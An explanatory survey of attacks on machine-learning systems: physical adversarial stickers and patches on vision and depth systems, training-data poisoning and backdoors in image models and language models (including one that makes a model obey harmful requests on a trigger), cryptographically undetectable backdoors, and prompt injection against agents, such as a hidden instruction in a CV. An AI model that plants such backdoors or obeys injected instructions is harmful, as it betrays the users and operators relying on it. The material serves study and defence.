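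Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could realistically copy a car's model. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, justified studying white-box attacks partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle to obtain a close approximation of its model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, say that no effective general method yet exists for doing this to commercial sign readers. Without one, an attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from a public model.

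### Making a change that survives the camera

The attacks described so far send exact pixel values to the model. An attacker who alters a physical object has to print the change and rely on a camera to capture it. The camera's distance and angle vary, the light changes, and the printer reproduces colours imperfectly, so a change of one brightness level may be lost. The attacker also usually controls only the object, while many digital attacks alter the background too.

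The standard solution is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It looks for one altered object x′ that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

maximise E[log P(t | T(x′))] − λ · E[d(T(x′), T(x))]

T is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and E is the average over all such transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label t. The second penalises visible differences from the original object x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In each round, the attack draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ along the average gradient.

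Suppose one pattern raises the wanted label's score by 5 from straight ahead but lowers it by 3 from the side, while another raises it by 2 from both positions. An ordinary attack on the frontal photograph would use the first pattern. Expectation over transformation uses the second, because it raises the score by an average of 2 across the two views, while the first raises it by an average of 1. An attack that works across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

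Athalye and colleagues, who had full access to the network they attacked, applied the method to the surface colours of 3D-printed objects. They simulated different distances, rotations, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, then photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The ImageNet network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and correctly in 2%. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%.

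### Patches, stickers and handwritten labels

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a conspicuous sticker that takes up a small part of the scene and may have any colours. During the search for its pattern, they pasted the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, so the finished patch did not depend on the scene around it. In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

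The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that must give each image one label learns to pick out the most striking item, and that the patch is more striking to the network than any real object. They designed the patch with full access to five networks, including VGG16. It had some effect on a phone app they had not designed it for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

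Eykholt and colleagues attacked a stop sign, where an error has more serious consequences. They combined photographs of real signs in varied conditions with simulated variations, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They confined the changes to a few patches. To position these, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few large changes, and saw where the changes gathered. The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti.

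Their network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, although its confidence was below 50% in four of them. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a smartphone. The network gave the same label in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled.

These figures are for an easy target. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, knew its parameters, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful cropping, the success rate on the photographs fell to about 70%. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene before identifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector.

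In 2021 OpenAI described an attack that needed no search. Its model CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and some of its internal units responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP label it a piggy bank. When the researchers attached a handwritten note saying "iPod" to an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in this answer than it had been without the note. OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they require only pen and paper. The attacker exploits the model's ability to read and does not need to know its parameters.

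### Signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs made without access to the model consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader in real driving. Wang and colleagues tested how far such results generalise, in work presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular 2023 and 2024 model-year cars. They used the three published sticker attacks that had shown physical transfer between models, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and made each with two different substitute models. Not every car reads both signs, so this left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, and they tested each three times.

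In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had fooled a commercial vehicle with it. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code, but their versions performed about as well as the originals or better against the substitute models.

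The other two combinations, both tested on the same car, hid the stop sign in every run. One of them used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time between academic models. An attack with a low average transfer rate can therefore still work consistently against a particular car.

One reason for the failures may be that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still acted on it a minute after the researchers hid it, and forgot it only after driving past its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the car might detect it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works 90% of the time, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory, some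 reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attacks with full access to the model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed to see the stop signs had it. The cars' models may have differed too much from the public substitutes for the attacks to carry over.

Memory also makes it easier to show the car a fake sign, because the fake has to fool the car only once. If each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the cars, so the 6.67% applies only to hiding real ones. They also ran the tests in sunshine at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park.

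### Stripes and depth

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The system matches each point in the left image to a point in the right and converts the shift between them into a distance:

distance = focal length × gap between cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, which would put it at 15 or 7.5 metres.

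Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this ambiguity by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The pattern made a self-driving system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The same weakness appeared in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in AI models. Because the ambiguity comes from the matching itself, an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how systems handle repeated patterns instead of adding more training examples, and tested the change in simulation and on a real vehicle.

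The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but the design matters. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeating pattern had almost no effect, and the system estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the patches far more effective, and these patches also misled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a camouflage pattern covered a whole object and was designed to blend it into the background. It caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan routes incorrectly.

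### How exposed are vehicles?

Gupta and Passerone collect many other ways of interfering with a vehicle's sensors. Researchers have used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a model classified as 80 km/h. Others have made reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night. 3D-printed shapes have also misled laser-based distance sensors (LiDAR). Gupta and Passerone conclude that a vehicle's sensor inputs are its most exposed part, because an attacker can use cheap objects and needs no access to the model or its training data.

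This ranking reflects how easy the attacks are to attempt more than how often they succeed. Gupta and Passerone note that the studies' results are hard to compare because they use different models, data and measures of success. A classifier's error on one image is also weak evidence of whether a car would brake or miss a sign, and the tests by Wang and colleagues show how much classifier errors and the car's behavior can differ.

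## What can an attacker do by tampering with training data or the model?

An attacker who tampers with a model before it is deployed can lower its overall accuracy, make it misclassify one chosen input, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker can do any of these by poisoning the training data, or by changing the parameters or training code directly if they have access to them.

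### Lowering accuracy

Poisoning that lowers accuracy is effective but easy to notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues in which an attacker who could alter 3% of the training data cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. Anyone who tests the model on clean data will see the drop and can refuse to use it.

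Systems that keep retraining on whatever data arrives are more exposed, because they may go untested between updates. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack on Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic and updated itself as it ran. Researchers showed that an attacker could make it learn rules that matched harmless traffic.

Poisoning can also make later evasion easier. Models tend to be easier to fool on kinds of input that were rare in their training data, and Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that poisoned examples can add more of these rare kinds.

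### An error on one chosen input

Suppose a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's newsletter. The retailer might be able to poison the filter if its own emails end up in the filter's training data. Evasion wouldn't work, because the retailer doesn't write the newsletter.

An attacker who controls the labels can add the target to the training data with the wrong label, but a person checking the labels would probably catch this. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has the correct label, so the attacker can leave pictures on the web for somebody else to collect and label.

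Shafahi and colleagues made such a poison from an ordinary picture b, say of a dog, and a target picture t, say of a particular fish:

p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the picture's features, the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps the picture looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. People who see the result correctly label it "dog".

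The last layer multiplies the features by weights w, so two pictures with similar features must get similar scores:

|w·φ(p) − w·φ(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖

Training adjusts the weights w until the model classifies the poison as a dog. The fish is not in the training data, so training does nothing to keep it classified as a fish, and the model tends to classify it as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network that already recognised images, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target, and a single poison always worked. Average test accuracy fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. However, the task suited the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison.

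When they retrained all the layers of another network, which sorted small pictures into ten categories, one poison was no longer enough. In the case they examined, the poison was a picture of a frog whose features resembled a particular aeroplane's. Retraining changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features looked like a frog's again, and the boundary hardly moved. With about 50 poisons per target, success rates reached 60%.

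This attacker knew the network and its parameters. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poisons that also work on networks the attacker doesn't know. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from scratch. This is a harder problem because the parameters depend on the poisons:

choose the poisons to minimise L(θ*, t, wrong label), where θ* = the parameters that training on the clean data and the poisons produces

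Solving this exactly would mean working through a whole training run for every set of poisons considered, so *MetaPoison* uses an approximation.

### How a backdoor forms

To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. The naive Bayes spam filter shows what happens next. Suppose that it trains on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 messages labelled legitimate. The attacker wrote 50 of the latter, and each of the 50 contains a made-up word that appears nowhere else. The filter counts how often the word occurs in each class, adding 1 to each count to avoid probabilities of zero:

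weight = log [(0 + 1)/5,002 ÷ (50 + 1)/5,002] = log (1/51) ≈ −3.9

The filter has learned from its training data that the word is strong evidence of legitimate mail, so the attacker can now put the word in spam to get it past the filter. Clean test messages never contain the word, so the backdoor barely affects measured accuracy.

Similarly, a neural network learns the pairing because responding to the trigger lowers the loss on the poisoned examples, and no clean example counteracts this. Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks, one that does the intended job and another that only detects the trigger and overrides the first when it is present. Training has to fit both into a single network.

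In BadNets, an early demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained a US street sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as someone might do with a downloaded model, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

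Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to exploit errors that a network trained without tampering already made, so they had to search for patterns that would work. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any sticker and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a way to prevent adversarial examples, since networks are meant to recognise features and treat inputs that have them differently.

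### Backdoors from 250 documents

Language models learn from text that anyone can put on the web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could supply.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish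 after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

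The spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. If the clean mail grows tenfold and the attacker still has 50 messages, the weight of the made-up word is still log(1/51), because the class sizes cancel. Neural networks don't work by counting, and Souly and colleagues give a different reason for them. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by the extra clean data.

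The same pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chatbot model, learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

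The study did not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot. Developers train a model further after this first stage, partly to make it safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives that training. The German backdoor slowly weakened with more clean training. The researchers also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or complex behaviours such as taking a harmful action in a particular situation.

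Anthropic plays down the study's value to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data at all. That may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset, which is a far larger share than the attack needed on any of their models.

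### Medical misinformation

Poisoned text can also teach a model false claims that it repeats whenever someone asks about the subject, with no trigger. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested this by adding AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

Harmful content in a model's output rose by 4.8% when researchers replaced one million of its 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles, and the researchers had generated 150,000 within 24 hours.

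NYU Langone reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. A benchmark can reveal a falsehood a model has learned only if one of its questions covers that falsehood. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing models directly with misinformation.

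Oermann's team also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its usefulness in a clinic would also depend on how often it flags good advice.

### Changing the parameters or the training code

Someone who can edit a model's file can change what the model says without poisoning its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, and its performance on other tasks held up. Anyone who downloads a model therefore has to trust whoever made it and every site that has hosted the file since.

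An attacker can also exploit the software libraries used for training. Training uses random numbers to set the initial parameters, shuffle the examples and vary them, for instance by cropping pictures. Computers usually generate these numbers by formula from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the formula can compute them all. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found popular machine learning libraries that set the seed from a fixed string or the system time.

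An attacker who controls the random numbers can attack a model without changing the data. Prabhu and colleagues collect earlier results in which changing the order of the training examples lowered accuracy or planted a backdoor. Some robustness certificates rely on testing a model on many randomly altered copies of an input, so rigged noise can also produce a false certificate. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds where a library uses random numbers and replaces insecure generators, with a moderate slowdown. It can also run statistical tests on the numbers, which is slower.

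### Backdoors that no test can find

Each new backdoor detector had prompted better-hidden backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

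Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one. The backdoored model works like this:

1. It treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, it returns the original model's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature.
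3. If the signature is valid, it returns the answer the attacker wants.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It covers a bank that can query the model but not read its parameters, because someone who read them might notice the signature checker.

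The second construction holds up even if the bank sees every parameter and all the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. The main example has one hidden layer:

f(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random and then fits the weights wᵢ to the data. The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that, for a secret key k, gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an input then shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the model's decision.

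To tell the rigged numbers from properly generated ones, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and base encryption on them. Statistical tests of the random numbers would therefore miss this attack too. The bank could prevent it by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the company had used them. One weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees an altered application next to the original can work out k and use it on any other application.

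These results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Even if some training method produced models with no adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a model in which every input had one, and no efficient test could tell it apart from those models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and describes how a defender could work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, without asking the model about the suspicious one.

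Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input. To get the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers back to x*. If the model returns 28 at a distance of 8 from x* and 30 at a distance of 10 in the same direction, the estimate at x* is 20. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, but can't corrupt the answers at many of the random points without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check.

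The method magnifies small errors. If each of the two answers could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by (10 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.1)/2 = 0.9. In the basic version, the magnification grows in proportion to the number of input features. An improved version reduces the magnification when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

The proofs assume that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees), and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the next words of a text meet these conditions. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

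### Backdoors planted through data alone

The undetectable backdoors of 2022 require an attacker who can modify the model or rig the training randomness, and someone who only puts documents on the web can't do either. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor introduced only through the labels of poisoned examples can't have the same kind of protection.

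The attacker labels some inputs as containing the trigger or not, then trains a model on them to recognise new triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the rule for what counts as a trigger is too hard to learn from examples, training fails for both of them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models classified about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their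 training examples without learning the rule.

The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and already has representative examples of the trigger. Getting those examples may be the hardest part. Kaneko tested an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. Each trigger consisted of one or more phrases, all of which had to appear. With one or two phrases, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

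The result applies to working out what the trigger is, not to detecting or removing a backdoor. It also excludes poisons whose content the attacker has optimised using the secret rule, so it doesn't cover every clean-label attack. Even so, it means that a company that trains its own model on scraped text is better placed than one that buys a finished model, because it can hope to reconstruct a backdoor once it has seen enough triggers. A purchased model may have a backdoor that no efficient test can reveal.

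## How are language models and agents manipulated through what they read?

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows text it reads as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The text may be in an email, web page, file or chat message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model in September, gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt with a known attack. The rate was 57% when the attacker was a program that had practised on the test tasks and the model had no extra safeguards.

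### One stream of text

Language models have this weakness because instructions and data reach them in the same form. When somebody asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model builds one long sequence of tokens:

input = operator's instructions + user's request + text of the page

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A sentence in a page the model reads enters this calculation the same way as a sentence from the user.

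The software does put special markers between the parts of the input. Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over text fetched from elsewhere. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to treat them as boundaries. Nothing in the network's structure stops a fetched page from influencing what the model does next, and the page has to influence the output for the model to summarize it.

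Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Ordinary language has no such separation. Users also sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as a program's installation manual, so a rule against ever doing this would make the model less useful. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

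### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For instance, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's refund rules. Many jailbreaks work this way, and the attacker can retry as often as the operator allows.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text that manipulates the model, and the user is usually the victim. The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that can act through other software, for example by sending emails or running code. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

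Browsing makes this worse, as Anthropic explains in an account of its browser defences. Any page, advertisement or embedded document an agent opens could contain an instruction, and a browser gives the agent many ways to act on it, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

Models resist direct injection better than indirect injection. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 1 in 35 indirect ones. The two tests presumably use different attacks, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

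Text that a user pastes into the chat arrives in the user's own message, although a stranger may have written it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than its predecessor Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but also says that the model is more likely to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weak spot is pasted text. A model trained to trust its user and distrust web pages could well have this problem, since pasted text follows the same marker as the user's own words.

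### A hidden line in a job application

Suppose a company asks a language model to score job applications from 1 to 10 and automatically invites everyone who scores at least 8. One applicant adds a line to the end of their CV, in white type on a white background, asking any AI that reads the document to give it a high score.

1. The company's software extracts the text from the file. It keeps the words and discards the colours, so the hidden line now looks like any other.
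2. The software joins the scoring instructions, the job description and the CV into one sequence.
3. The model predicts the score that should come next. Without the extra line, 5 might be the most likely. If the model treats the line as part of its instructions, 9 or 10 becomes more likely.
4. The system sends an invitation. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV.

The applicant doesn't need to know which model the company uses. A model that recognises the line as an attempt to manipulate it can ignore it or point it out to the recruiter, but the applicant has lost little by trying.

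An applicant could also pad the CV with impressive keywords, much as spammers padded advertisements with words from office mail. Padding changes the evidence that the model weighs, whereas the hidden line adds no evidence about the applicant and works only if it changes the task the model performs. A model that follows the hidden line might still list the applicant's qualifications accurately while returning a 10.

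### How this differs from changing pixels

An attacker who alters a photograph looks for a small change δ that produces the wrong label. An attacker who plants text is looking for something else:

choose the text d that maximises P(unwanted action | operator's instructions, user's request, d)

This problem has no perturbation budget ε, because nobody compares the page with an original. The applicant used white type so that a recruiter wouldn't notice the text, but an attacker can use visible text on a page that only agents are likely to open. In practice, the attacker is limited by the need to get the text to the agent and past any filters.

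Searching for an attack on text also differs from searching for one on images. A pixel value can rise from 120 to 121, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "invoice" to "receipt". The gradient can still show which direction would help, but a step in that direction usually doesn't land on a word. An attacking program can use the gradient to suggest which words to try, or ignore it and keep whichever variations work, as black-box attacks on images do.

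This should make text harder to attack, but people can also write the attacks themselves. Anyone can think of ways to make a request more convincing, whereas attacking an image requires pixel changes that nobody can work out by eye. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, and it builds its test sets from their entries. Its automated attacker, Shade, combines search and reinforcement learning with insights from human attackers.

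An agent that obeys a planted instruction makes a different kind of error from an image classifier that mislabels a panda. The agent may have understood every word correctly and been wrong only about whose instruction it was. The correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who took it, but whether an agent should forward some messages depends on who asked. Testers therefore can't simply compare the agent's output with a correct label. They set up a task, plant the text and check whether the agent carries out the attacker's action.

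### Success rates with known attacks

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from the competitions, across 37 scenarios. AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart helped create it. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The agent may be writing code, calling other programs as tools, or operating a computer through its screen.

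On this benchmark, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other models may have had such protections, so this difference probably didn't favor the Claude models.

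Models from late 2025 were much more vulnerable to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved greatly.

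These rates can't be read as a single trend, because the attacks changed along with the models. Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0% at release, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, The Decoder reported. By September the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

The September tests also included a fallback, in which a safety filter sends requests to an older model if they look like hacking or dangerous biology. Anthropic found that the fallback did not weaken the models on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely reason for the rise.

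The figures for repeated attempts contain some further information. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.7% and k = 100, this gives 99%, but the measured rate for Opus 4.5 was 63%, probably because p varies from task to task. The agent is fooled within a few attempts on some tasks and resists all hundred on others. A low average can therefore hide a few tasks on which the agent is easy to fool, and an attacker who finds one of these has no reason to try the others.

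### Attackers who practise

A test with a fixed set of attacks shows how well a model resists those attacks, but a real attacker can keep writing new ones until one works. As with images, a failed attack proves little about a model's robustness. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on attacks that resemble the test.

Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that worked on several models in the competitions. Models that took part tend to do worse on it because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that did not take part, to keep the comparison fair. This limits the published rates to measuring how well attacks transfer to models they were not written to attack.

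Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a program that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The browser tests reused attacks that had worked on Opus 4.7 against newer models, with ten attempts per scenario.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The safeguards are probes that check incoming text for injected instructions and, in the browser, a filter that can block the agent's actions. All the models reasoned in writing before they acted.

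| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 2.64% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |
| Operating a computer by its screen, 14 scenarios | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Coding, original Shade, 40 scenarios | 9.26% → 2.05% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade, same 40 scenarios | 56.87% → 12.80% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |

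The two coding rows are the most informative because they show how heavily the success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 in the same scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

Something similar may have happened with an earlier model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding setting with no extra safeguards. That is a good result against the attacker of the time, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do against the attacker Gray Swan had by September.

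The attacker also affects which setting looks more dangerous. With the known attacks, Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. With Shade, coding was much weaker than computer use. A company that relied only on the benchmark to decide where to use an agent might therefore choose the less safe setting.

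Some of the progress holds up against Shade, particularly when models operate a computer through its screen. In this setting, 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Against Fable 5.1, the same number of attempts produced at least one success in only 2 of 14 scenarios, about 14%. The attacks may have changed between the two reports, but they would have to be much weaker in the later one to account for the whole difference.

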